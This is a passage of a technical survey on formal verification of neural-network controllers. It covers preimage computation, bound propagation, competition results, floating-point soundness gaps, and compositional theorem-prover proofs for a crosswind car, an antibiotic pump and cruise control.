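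Researchers who verify networks call this set a preimage. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) define the preimage of a set of outputs as all the inputs within a region of interest that the network maps into that set. A feed-forward network always finishes and returns one output for each input, so the preimage is exactly the weakest precondition, restricted to that region.

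### Why exact preimages are expensive

Once we fix which units are on, every ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, and the network reduces to a single linear formula. The inputs that produce a given pattern of on and off units form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and a linear postcondition only adds more flat sides. The exact preimage is therefore a union of polytopes, with at most one for each pattern. A network with n units has 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many of them, like "on, on" above, never occur, but finding out which takes work.

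A cleverer method is unlikely to remove this growth in general, because a network can encode any logic puzzle. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses such an encoding to build test cases. Each input stands for a variable that is true (1) or false (0). The unit max(0, 1 − a − b) returns 1 if a and b are both 0, and 0 if either is 1, so it detects violations of the clause "a or b". For "not a", 1 − a replaces a. With one unit per clause and every input 0 or 1, the output y1 = 1 − (the sum of these units) equals 1 exactly when every clause holds. Inputs of ½, which are neither true nor false, could also make y1 equal 1, so a second output, y2, adds up a − max(0, 2a − 1) over all the variables. This term is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

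The preimage of "y1 = 1 and y2 = 0" is then the complete list of solutions to the puzzle. Deciding whether the list is empty is the standard NP-complete problem. Counting its members is the standard problem of a class called #P, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. Anyone who could compute exact preimages quickly could also count solutions quickly, which is one way to see why the task is #P-hard, as an earlier paper by Marzari and others (2023) proved. (Manino and colleagues also had to repair the construction they started from. Its authors had meant one condition to force inputs close to 0 or 1, but every number between 0 and 1 satisfies it.)

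Hardness results describe the worst case, but how hard a particular network is to verify also depends on how it is built. A unit whose sum stays positive throughout the region of interest is called stable and needs no case split. The Relusplitter test problems are made by turning a network into another that computes the same function with fewer stable units. Because the two networks compute the same function, they have the same weakest precondition for every postcondition, but the second is harder to verify.

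### Bounds in place of exact answers

Most tools check only whether every input in a given box P leads to an acceptable output, that is, whether P implies wp(network, Q). This check is still NP-complete for ReLU networks, but rough arithmetic often settles it.

Suppose both inputs of the small network lie between 0 and 0.8. The crudest method tracks the range of each number separately. Both differences lie between −0.8 and 0.8, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 0.8, and their sum is at most 1.6. This bound doesn't prove y ≤ 1, even though the true maximum is 0.8, because the method ignores the fact that the two units can't both be large at once.

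Linear relaxation keeps track of how both terms of y depend on d = x1 − x2. When d is between −0.8 and 0.8, max(0, d) is at most (d + 0.8)/2, and max(0, −d) is at most (0.8 − d)/2. Adding these linear bounds cancels d and gives y ≤ 0.8, which proves the property.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, does this for large networks. It breaks the function into elementary operations, puts straight lines above and below each one, and combines the lines until it has a linear function of the inputs that bounds the output. The extreme values of a linear function on a box are at the corners, so the final check is quick. If the bound is too loose, the tool splits the box and repeats the calculation on each piece, where the lines fit more tightly. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of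 pieces at once.

In the example, even the crude method works if the input ranges are split. Cutting both ranges at 0.4 gives four quarters. If both inputs are in the lower half, or both in the upper half, each unit is at most 0.4 and the sum is at most 0.8. In the other two quarters, one unit is off throughout and the other is at most 0.8, so all four quarters pass. Splitting doesn't remove the hardness of the problem, because in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially, and the running time grows with it.

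The same lines can approximate a preimage. Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, write the postcondition as g ≥ 0 and bound g from below and above by linear functions of the input. The postcondition holds wherever the lower bound is at least zero, so these inputs form an inner approximation of the preimage. The inputs where the upper bound is at least zero include the whole preimage and possibly more, so they form an outer approximation.

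For the small network, g is 1 − y. If both inputs range from 0 to 2, the simplest lines bound y only between 0 and 2, so the inner approximation is empty and the outer one is the whole box. Cutting both ranges at 1 divides the box into quarters, two of which lie inside the preimage. In the other two, one unit is always off, so the formula is exact and removes a triangle from the corner of each. The four pieces together give the exact preimage, which is three quarters of the box.

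### Which errors a proof can tolerate

A proof can use an inner approximation of the preimage, because if P lies inside the approximation, it also lies inside the preimage. An outer approximation cannot prove the claim, because it may contain inputs that lead to bad outputs, but it can refute the claim if part of P falls outside it. Monotonicity makes inner approximations safe at every layer. If a tool replaces an intermediate condition with a smaller set, the final precondition may be smaller than the true one but never larger.

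If we start from the bad outputs, we need the reverse, an outer approximation of the inputs that lead to them, and must show that P doesn't overlap it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes states that *must* lead into a given set whatever the disturbance from states that *may* lead into it under some disturbance. The "must" states are the weakest precondition under demonic choice. They are the states we need for a goal, but for an unsafe set we need the "may" states. On the windy line, an agent that stands still at position 5 may end up at 6 but isn't certain to, so using the "must" states for the unsafe set would count position 5 as safe.

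Sampling gives a weaker result. Marzari and colleagues label 20,000 random inputs as good or bad, train many small decision trees that cut the input space into boxes, and keep the boxes where every sample was good. They then draw more samples from each box that has too few. If less than 99.5% of a box were good, the chance that 1,379 random samples would all pass is below 0.001, since 0.995¹³⁷⁹ is just under that. This calculation requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

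The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. With a thousand candidate boxes, the individual risks add up to 1, so there is no guarantee that every accepted box is as good as it should be. Doubling the number of samples per box is enough to fix this, because it reduces each risk to about one in a million.

Marzari and colleagues compared their method, RF-ProVe, with an exact method and with PREMAP, which computes inner approximations guaranteed to contain no bad inputs. The test networks output either advice for avoiding aircraft collisions (VCAS) or actions in three simulated control tasks. They set a coverage target of 90% for VCAS and Dubins rejoin (a formation-flying task) and 75% for the other two tasks.

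| Task | Method | Polytopes | Share of preimage covered | Bad inputs included | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
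| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The exact method could not handle the networks for the last three tasks. PREMAP's coverage figures are estimates from 10,000 samples, but an error in them would affect only the estimate of how much of the preimage PREMAP missed.

Even an error of 0.3% matters, because one bad state is enough to break an invariant. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using sampled boxes only to guide training. The boxes show where a network still violates its conditions, and the researchers train it further on examples from those places. An exact solver then has to prove that the final network meets the conditions, so a mistake in the boxes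 can waste training time but can't produce a false proof.

### How large a network the tools can handle

The annual competition for these tools gives the best picture of their scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 (94%), proving that the property holds in 1,982 cases and finding counterexamples in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect.

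Splitting accounts for much of this success. A deliberately simple entry that searched for counterexamples and then tried bound propagation without splitting proved only 544 properties.

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which concern small changes to particular images, from one pixel up to all 150,528 input values. The same tool settled only 123 of 200 problems about two vision transformers (the architecture behind language models, adapted to images), each with fewer than 80,000 parameters. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on the size of the input region, the types of operation, and how many units can switch within the region.

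An invariant usually needs a proof over the whole state space, which is far larger than the region around one image. The leading tools solved all 12 problems in one competition set of this kind, but the networks had between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and the systems had at most six state variables.

A few results also raise doubts about the tools' reliability. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, returned "holds" for all 200 transformer problems. It may be better at them, but the people who set these problems had removed those with known counterexamples, and the competition accepts "holds" unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A faulty tool that always answered "holds" would have got the same score. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect, along with 94 from the fourth-placed tool and one from α,β-CROWN. The verifier is therefore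 part of the trusted base. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require tools to supply, with each "holds", a proof that a separate program could check.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Many verifiers reason about networks as if computers calculated with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after every operation, so the order of addition can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (−10⁸ + 10⁸) + 1 is 1, but −10⁸ + (10⁸ + 1) is 0, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000. Different machines and software libraries add in different orders, so the same weights and input can give different outputs.

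Rounding can also break properties that obviously hold for real numbers. Manino and colleagues use the example of x/(1 + |x|), a common substitute for sigmoid functions (S-shaped alternatives to ReLU) because it takes less computation. Over the reals, this function never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for an x roughly 0.000003 larger. A proof over the reals that relied on the function never decreasing would be correct, but the program would still violate the proof's conclusion. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which such discrepancies were large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that network verifiers produce.

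The direct remedy is to verify the code that runs. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight leading software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

The researchers found the right answers for the simplest functions by running them on every possible 32-bit input. A function of one variable has only about 4.3 billion such inputs, so testing them all proves whether a property holds. These tests showed that 13 of 57 textbook properties of activation functions fail in floating-point arithmetic. But a function of two such variables has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs, too many to test exhaustively.

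A safety margin is more practical. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) includes a theorem about a learned function that always stays within a margin m of the true one. The inputs where the learned function is at most g include every input where the true function is at most g − m, and none where the true function exceeds g + m. The same inequality applies to rounding. If rounding never changes the small network's output by more than 0.001, a proof that y ≤ 0.999 over the reals guarantees y ≤ 1 on the machine. Someone still has to establish the 0.001 bound for the particular hardware and order of operations. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding in its own bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

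The competition's organisers had to deal with the same gap. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample can overrule a proof only if it satisfies the conditions exactly when evaluated with one fixed version of the software.

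### Conditions on pixels

A network is therefore compositional in the sense that one can calculate its weakest precondition layer by layer. But the conditions between layers are inequalities about hidden units, and in general nobody can tell whether they are reasonable. So the people who write and check the specification have to work with conditions on the inputs and outputs alone.

The method's hardest problem with networks that read images is describing the unsafe inputs in terms of pixels. Suppose a car may keep driving only if there is no pedestrian in the image. The network scores each image for the presence of a pedestrian, and the postcondition is a score of at least 0.5. In principle, a tool can calculate the preimage, which is the set of all images that meet this postcondition. We must then show that the preimage contains every image with a pedestrian in it, but nobody knows how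 to write "there is a pedestrian in it" as a condition on pixels. If we had such a condition, the car could use it to detect pedestrians without the network. Marzari and colleagues left image datasets out of their experiments partly because a region of pixel space has no meaning that would help a safety analysis.

The usual substitute is to start from an image that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to it don't affect the result. One set of competition problems does this for a simplified version of YOLO, an object detector. In 66 of 72 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one detection of the original object survives every permitted change to the image. Such proofs would be useful for a pedestrian detector, but each covers only one photograph and its near copies. Another set, MetaRoom, replaces arbitrary pixel changes with camera movements, which are closer to what happens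 to a robot. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

Language has the same difficulty. The safeNLP problems represent each sentence as a point in a 30-dimensional space and draw a box around a sentence and its generated paraphrases. The network has to classify every point in the box correctly, which it did in 418 of 1,080 cases. But the box can contain points that match no sentence, and it can leave out paraphrases that were not generated.

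A more ambitious approach puts a second network, a generator, in front of the one under test. The generator takes a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, along with others that stand for variations in the scene, and produces an image, which the network under test then reads. One can then write the precondition for the combined network in metres. The property to prove is that if the distance is within a certain narrow range, the estimate is within a slightly wider one. In the competition, the best tools proved 8 of 21 such properties and refuted 12. In a similar problem, where an image-based controller steers a taxiing aircraft and the inputs are the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, the tools proved 59 of 60 properties.

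The generator supplies the relation between states and images that was missing for the tank's camera, but it also becomes part of the trusted base. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it excludes a pedestrian pushing a bicycle at dusk if the generator never produces such an image.

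## A car in a crosswind and a drug pump: proofs that use a network through its specification

Conditions on a network's inputs are much easier to write when the inputs are a few measurements instead of an image. The input might be a position sensor's reading for a network that steers a car, or the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood for one that controls a drug pump. Engineers can then specify what the network must do in ordinary units and use that specification in a proof about the car or the patient. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) do this for both systems in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*.

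### Splitting the proof in two

They write a system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it, and W is a model of the physical world. People wrote S and W using concepts like distance and velocity, so a proof can work through their definitions one at a time. They argue that N "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition", because the numbers that store what it has learned don't correspond to anything a person could name.

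This claim concerns only the third sense of "compositional" from the discussion of the tank controller, which is that a person can understand the conditions between the parts. A solver can still work through N layer by layer. The claim is also stronger than the proof needs, because the proof would not change if somebody found a hidden unit that tracked the car's velocity.

Daggitt and colleagues avoid looking inside N by choosing a condition ψ on its inputs and outputs. If Φ is the safety property of the whole system, they need two statements:

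- ψ(N)
- for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

Marabou, a solver of the kind described in the previous section, proves the first. The second doesn't mention the network, so a person can prove it in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of the proof. Substituting N for f then gives Φ(W(S(N))). This is the substitution theorem with the network treated as a black box. The system is safe with ψ in the network's place, and N refines ψ, so the system is safe with N.

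Neither interactive theorem provers nor automated tools could easily verify the whole system alone. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network verified purely inside an interactive theorem prover had a few hundred neurons. Automated tools that track the network and its surroundings together can handle larger networks, but they usually cover a limited number of steps, rarely more than a few hundred. A person working in a theorem prover can use an invariant, which covers runs of any length.

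The two halves must also use the same ψ. Teuber and others had earlier split a proof this way, using a prover based on differential dynamic logic (a logic for systems that mix computation and continuous motion), but they combined the halves by hand. Vehicle is a language that lets an engineer write ψ once. Its compiler translates ψ into queries for Marabou and into a file for the theorem prover Agda, Rocq, Isabelle or Imandra. It can also turn ψ into a loss function that measures how badly a network violates ψ, and training then tries to reduce that loss.

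### Keeping the car on the road

The car problem is older than the networks. Boyer, Green and Moore introduced it in 1990, in *The use of a formal simulator*, with a conventional controller. A car drives along a straight road that is 6 units wide, so its sideways position p must stay between −3 and 3. It has a sideways velocity v, and a crosswind w pushes it. Each step goes as follows:

- The wind changes by at most 1, from w to w′.
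- The car moves to p′ = p + v + w′.
- The sensor returns a reading s′ that is within 0.25 of p′.
- The controller changes the velocity to v′ = v + f(s′, s), where s is the previous reading.

Everything starts at 0. The wind's changes and the sensor's errors are demonic choices.

The condition |p| ≤ 3 is not an invariant by itself, because a car at 2.9 with a high velocity will leave the road at the next step. A better quantity to track is p + v + w, which is where the car will be next if the wind doesn't change. The invariant has three parts:

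|p + v + w| < 2, |p| < 3 and |s − p| ≤ 0.25.

Suppose it holds before a step. The new position is p + v + w plus the change in the wind, so |p′| < 2 + 1 = 3. The car is still on the road, and both readings are below 3.25 in size.

It remains to show that p′ + v′ + w′ is below 2 in size. The car has just moved by v + w′, so v + w′ = p′ − p, and therefore

p′ + v′ + w′ = p′ + (v + w′) + f(s′, s) = 2p′ − p + f(s′, s).

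The controller knows only s′ and s, not p′ and p. Replacing the positions with the readings changes the result by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. Since 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, the invariant survives if the controller satisfies

|f(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 whenever |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25.

This condition is ψ. The invariant also holds at the start, so the car stays on the road forever. ψ requires the controller to cancel a straight-line forecast of the next reading to within 1.25. The forecast is 2s′ − s, where s and s′ are the last two readings, so readings of 1 and 1.5 give a forecast of 2.

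The number 1.25 cannot be any larger. Consider a controller that always misses by 1.24 in the same direction, so that f(s′, s) = s − 2s′ + 1.24. Two misleading readings followed by a gust take the car almost to the edge:

| Step | Change in wind | Sensor error | Position | Reading | Output of f | p + v + w afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.99 |
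| 3 | +1 | 0 | 2.99 | 2.99 | −4.25 | 0.99 |

If ψ allowed misses of 1.29, the same events would put the car at 3.04.

The same algebra gives the limit for other conditions. If the wind can change by up to a and the sensor can be wrong by up to e, the controller must cancel the forecast to within 3 − a − 3e. Sensor error therefore reduces the limit three times as much as an equal change in wind. If the wind can change by up to 1 and the sensor can be wrong by up to two thirds, the limit is zero and no controller can meet the specification ψ.

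Although the theorem is about functions, its derivation doesn't require f to give the same output for the same readings. It would also work for a controller that chose its outputs at random, or one that engineers replaced halfway through the journey, as long as every output satisfied ψ. After retraining, only ψ(N) needs a new proof.

ψ does not preserve everything that the original controller guaranteed. Boyer, Green and Moore also proved that their car returns to its course if the wind stays steady for four sampling intervals. The controller in the table satisfies ψ, but with a steady wind and a perfect sensor it would drive at 1.24 units from the centre indefinitely.

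This control problem is easy, since the formula f(s′, s) = s − 2s′ satisfies ψ with no error. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) uses a network with more than 20,000 nodes, which it admits is "complete overkill", to show that network size no longer limits what one can prove in a theorem prover. Earlier work had managed 10 or 20 nodes. A realistic car would also have to reach waypoints or avoid obstacles, which would give a network something to learn within the limits set by ψ.

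### What the solver receives

Networks train better on inputs of a standard size, so the software around this one converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8. ψ is stated in metres, but Marabou needs a condition on the converted numbers. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) shows the two queries that Vehicle generates. Both restrict the converted inputs x0 and x1 to the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625. The first also requires 16x0 − 8x1 + y ≤ 2.75, where y is the network's output, and the second requires the same sum to be at least 5.25. These are the two ways to violate ψ, so if neither query has a solution, the network satisfies ψ.

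The conversion is simple here, but someone has to prove that the condition on the converted numbers implies the condition in metres. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to do this the "embedding gap". Generating the queries automatically lets people review the version in metres. An engineer may well know that a sensor can be off by more than 0.25 metres, but probably wouldn't spot the same mistake in 0.09375.

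### Dosing an antibiotic

The second system is a pump that gives patients vancomycin, an antibiotic. The network computes a dose from the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a limit, C_safe.

Daggitt and colleagues model the body as a single volume of blood, V. The blood absorbs the drug at a rate k_a and eliminates it at a rate k_e. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes

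C(D, t) = D × k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) × (e^(−k_e t) − e^(−k_a t))

to the concentration. The contribution rises to a peak at t* = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e) and falls from then on. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions of all doses so far.

The specification requires that, for every allowed input,

current concentration + C(new dose, t*) ≤ C_safe.

The file exported to Rocq sets k_a = 4.5, k_e = 3.5, V = 10 and C_safe = 30, with 2 units of time between doses. With these values, the peak comes after about 0.25 units of time, and a dose D raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415 × D. The network may give a dose of up to about 722 when the concentration is 0, but only about 241 when it is 20.

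The proof is an induction on the number of doses. Before the latest dose, the concentration is safe by the induction hypothesis. After it, the contributions of the older doses are falling, so their total never exceeds its value at the moment of the latest dose. The latest dose never contributes more than its peak. Under the specification, that value plus the peak is at most C_safe, so the concentration stays within the limit at every moment, however many doses follow.

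This argument only works if every older dose has already peaked, so the theorem requires at least t* between doses. Without this restriction, the pump could give a dose of 722 when the concentration is 0 and take another reading before the blood has absorbed any of the drug. The reading would still be about 0, so the specification would allow another 722, and the concentration would climb to nearly 60. Daggitt and colleagues think a real device could plausibly enforce the restriction. If one does, whatever enforces it becomes part of the trusted base.

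Marabou accepts only linear conditions, so the specification replaces the two exponentials at t* with decimal bounds, such as 0.4149 and 0.415. The Rocq proof then shows that the bounds are correct. It has about 1,200 lines and uses existing libraries for derivatives, continuity and limits. Agda, which was enough for the car, has no comparable libraries. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe forever.

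The network has 5 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and one output. The researchers trained it with Vehicle's loss function to show that a network can meet the specification, and Marabou confirmed that this one does.

Daggitt and colleagues also had to adapt the specification because Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities. In the exported file, the network must keep the predicted peak strictly below 30 when the concentration is at most 29.7. Every dose must be greater than zero, and when the concentration is between 29.7 and 30, the dose must also be less than 0.001. Taken literally, the exported conditions don't imply the original inequality, although Daggitt and colleagues say that the properties in their specification file are enough for the main theorem. At a concentration of exactly 30, any positive dose takes the predicted peak above 30, by less than 0.00005. This makes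 no practical difference, since with these numbers less than 1% of a dose's peak remains when the next dose is due, but a formal proof would still have to account for it.

The specification also doesn't require the doses to cure anyone. A network that gave every patient a dose of 0.0005 would pass all these checks, much like the agent on the windy line that always steps back. The guarantee covers only patients within the stated ranges, such as ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 (presumably in kilograms). For a patient who weighs 105, the network could return any dose.

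### What the theorem prover takes on trust

The files exported to Rocq, the theorem prover, declare the network as an unknown function and add Marabou's results as axioms, which Rocq accepts without proof. If a bug makes Marabou report that ψ holds when it doesn't, Rocq will still accept the theorem about the patient.

The Vehicle manual's page *Exporting a specification to an ITP* (interactive theorem prover) describes a somewhat stricter option. Rocq can call Vehicle, which looks up the stored result and compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of each file with the one it recorded during verification. This catches a network retrained since then, but it doesn't repeat the solver's work. Agda makes a similar call but can miss a change to the network within a single session. Isabelle users must make sure themselves that the exported file is up to date.

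The proofs also rely on Vehicle translating specifications correctly. In 2024, Daggitt and colleagues reported machine-checked proofs that it does so for training and for the solver, but these proofs did not cover the translation for theorem provers. The 2026 paper gives a written argument for the part of that translation that handles logical conditions, and describes the risk of a mismatch as low because the language is small.

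The paper's appendix prints the files that Vehicle generated for the car, and the printed Rocq version contains an error. The Agda and Imandra versions add 4 to each reading and divide the result by 8. The Rocq version lacks the brackets around the addition, so by the usual order of operations it divides 4 by 8 and adds 0.5 to the reading. The axiom would then describe the network on inputs from −2.75 to 3.75, whereas Marabou checked it only on inputs from 0.09375 to 0.90625. The error may exist only in the printed listing, but Rocq could not detect it in either case, because it has no network to compare the axiom with.

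W is an assumption too. The car model lets the wind and the velocity grow without limit, so after 100 gusts in the same direction, the wind speed is 100 and the car is steering against it at about the same speed. The model also records the position only once per step, and Daggitt and colleagues say that continuous equations would describe the car better. The pump model assumes that k_a and k_e are known and constant for each patient. The Rocq proof works for any two different positive values, but if a patient's kidneys start to fail during treatment, their k_e no longer matches the one in the specification.

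Both examples started from a specification and then found a network to satisfy it. They show that such networks exist and that the proofs can be combined, but not how often a controller trained only for performance would satisfy a useful ψ. Daggitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that networks often fail to learn such properties from data alone.

### Proofs that another program can check

Daggitt and colleagues plan to remove the solver from the trusted base by having it produce a proof for the theorem prover to check. The file that Vehicle exports to Isabelle already allows for this, because it states ψ as an assumption about an unspecified network rather than as a global axiom. If someone later supplies the actual network and a proof of ψ, Isabelle can turn every result that depends on the assumption into a result about that network.

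Proving the solver correct would be nearly infeasible because solvers are large and complicated. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) explains that checking the solver's proofs is worthwhile only if the checker is much simpler than the solver and the checker's code comes with strong guarantees. Marabou's checker can be simple because of the Farkas lemma, which implies that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, multiplying the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction. Finding those numbers may take a long search, but checking them takes only arithmetic.

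For example, the small network from the previous section computes the distance between its two inputs. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 0.8, and Marabou has to show that y ≥ 1 is impossible. When the first unit is on and the second is off, y = x1 − x2. Adding x1 ≤ 0.8 and −x2 ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 0.8, which contradicts y ≥ 1. Every multiplier here is 1. The other on/off patterns need similar contradictions, so the full proof is a tree with one branch per case and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

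Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, built a checker for these trees in Imandra. It uses exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors. They proved that it uses the Farkas lemma correctly and that the two cases for each ReLU cover all the possibilities, but left proving the whole checker correct to future work. On 90 queries about a robot's navigation network, Marabou's original checker, written in C++ without such guarantees, took about 0.05 seconds per proof on average. The Imandra checker took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. The researchers attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make verification easier, so a faster version seems possible.

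The proofs can also become extremely large, because a solver records many intermediate facts that the proof doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to find and delete these facts, which adds between 7% and 20% to the solver's running time. *TorchLean* (2026) instead moves more of the verifier into the theorem prover. It uses Lean, another theorem prover, to define networks formally and check certificates about them. Its developers are still working on implementing the full α,β-CROWN method in Lean.

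Checked proofs would remove the risk of solver bugs, but the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic would remain. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this difference in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks that detect the precision and order of the floating-point operations on the machine where they run, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A safety margin below 1.25 may be enough for a controller that its own engineers trained to meet ψ, but for a network from an untrusted source, ψ(N) would have to be proved for the arithmetic of the machine that will run it.

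## Aircraft collision avoidance and cruise control: networks checked against a safe range of actions

For the car in a crosswind, someone had to work out by hand what the network must do. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) derive requirements of this kind from existing safety proofs. Engineers often prove the safety of a controller that leaves most decisions open, such as a cruise control that may do anything as long as the car can still brake in time. Their method, VerSAILLE, turns such a proof into a specification and checks a network against it.

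### Permitting every safe action

The proofs use differential dynamic logic, whose programs contain assignments, tests, choices, loops, and differential equations for how physical quantities change over time. The formula [α]ψ is true in exactly the states from which every run of the program α that terminates ends with ψ true. It is therefore a weakest precondition under demonic choice, except that α doesn't have to terminate. KeYmaera X is the theorem prover for this logic.

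A loop in this logic may stop after any number of rounds, and a differential equation may stop at any moment. "Every run" therefore includes runs cut off at any time. This means a proof covers trips of any length and the moments between decisions. For example, it would account for a dip in the tank's water level halfway through a cycle.

The controller in such a proof is usually a control envelope, a program that lists the permitted actions in each state and picks one arbitrarily. The choice is demonic, meaning the proof must hold whichever action is picked, so one proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope.

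The running example is a car following another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative when the cars are getting closer), and a the rate at which v changes. Full braking means a = B and full acceleration means a = −A. (The paper's formulas don't all use the same sign for a, but this one fits the conditions below.) The controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds, and the envelope gives it three options:

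- It may always brake fully.
- It may keep its speed (a = 0) if 2B(p + Tv) > v².
- It may choose any a from −A to B if 2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)² and the gap doesn't close before the next decision.

Under full braking, the gap between the cars shrinks by v²/2B before they stop getting closer. The conditions therefore require that the car still have room to brake if it waits the full T seconds before deciding again.

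The invariant is p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², so the gap must be at least the braking distance. The quantity 2Bp − v² changes at the rate 2v(B − a), which is zero when a = B, so full braking never uses up the margin. (If the two sides are exactly equal, the gap reaches zero just as the cars stop getting closer, so a careful version would use > instead of ≥.)

Teuber and colleagues set A = B = 100 and T = 0.1. If the gap is shrinking at 50 units per second, the braking distance is 12.5 and the envelope permits the following:

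| Gap | Permitted values of a |
|---|---|
| 20 | Above −43.7, so the car may even accelerate |
| 15 | Above 47.5 |
| 12.6 | Above 97.8 |

### From the envelope to a query

A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that is true exactly when the envelope permits a given action in a given state. The specification requires the network's output to satisfy this formula for all p and v that satisfy the invariant. The solver receives the negation of this specification and searches for a p between 0 and 100 and a v between −200 and 200 that satisfy the invariant but for which the network's output fits none of the three options.

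If there is no such pair, the network refines the envelope wherever the invariant holds, so the safety proof also applies to the network. To state this in the logic, Teuber and colleagues define a program that behaves exactly like the network, but nobody has to analyse that program within the logic. The network may do anything outside the invariant, because the system never reaches those states.

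The query contains v², but solvers for networks usually accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues wrote a second method, Mosaic, which replaces each curve with simpler pieces. For example, for speeds between 0 and 100, it can replace the braking distance with two steps, requiring a gap of 12.5 at speeds up to 50 and a gap of 50 at higher speeds. Mosaic then cuts the input space into tiles and sends the solver a linear query for each.

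A counterexample to one of these queries may be an artefact of the approximation. Mosaic therefore uses an exact solver to check the original condition in the region around the counterexample where the same units are on. Within that region, the network is a single linear formula. This check makes the method complete, meaning it eventually either proves the property or finds a real violation.

Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 units. Their tool found that the network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, some of which led to crashes. They trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs in the failing regions. After two rounds, the tool proved the network safe for trips of any length, except at gaps below 0.08, where a backup controller can brake instead. The check took about two minutes.

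They also tried four tools that follow the car and its controller forward in time. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009% of the states.

The researchers tried to get an unlimited guarantee from NNV by using it to show that no trajectory leaves the invariant. NNV cannot represent the invariant's curved edge, so they had to leave out the states closest to it. With some settings, NNV then "verified" the original network for gaps between 2 and 3, even though that network has known counterexamples. A check that skips these states proves very little, because a controller is most likely to fail near the edge of the invariant.

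### Near-collisions that a safe advisory could have avoided

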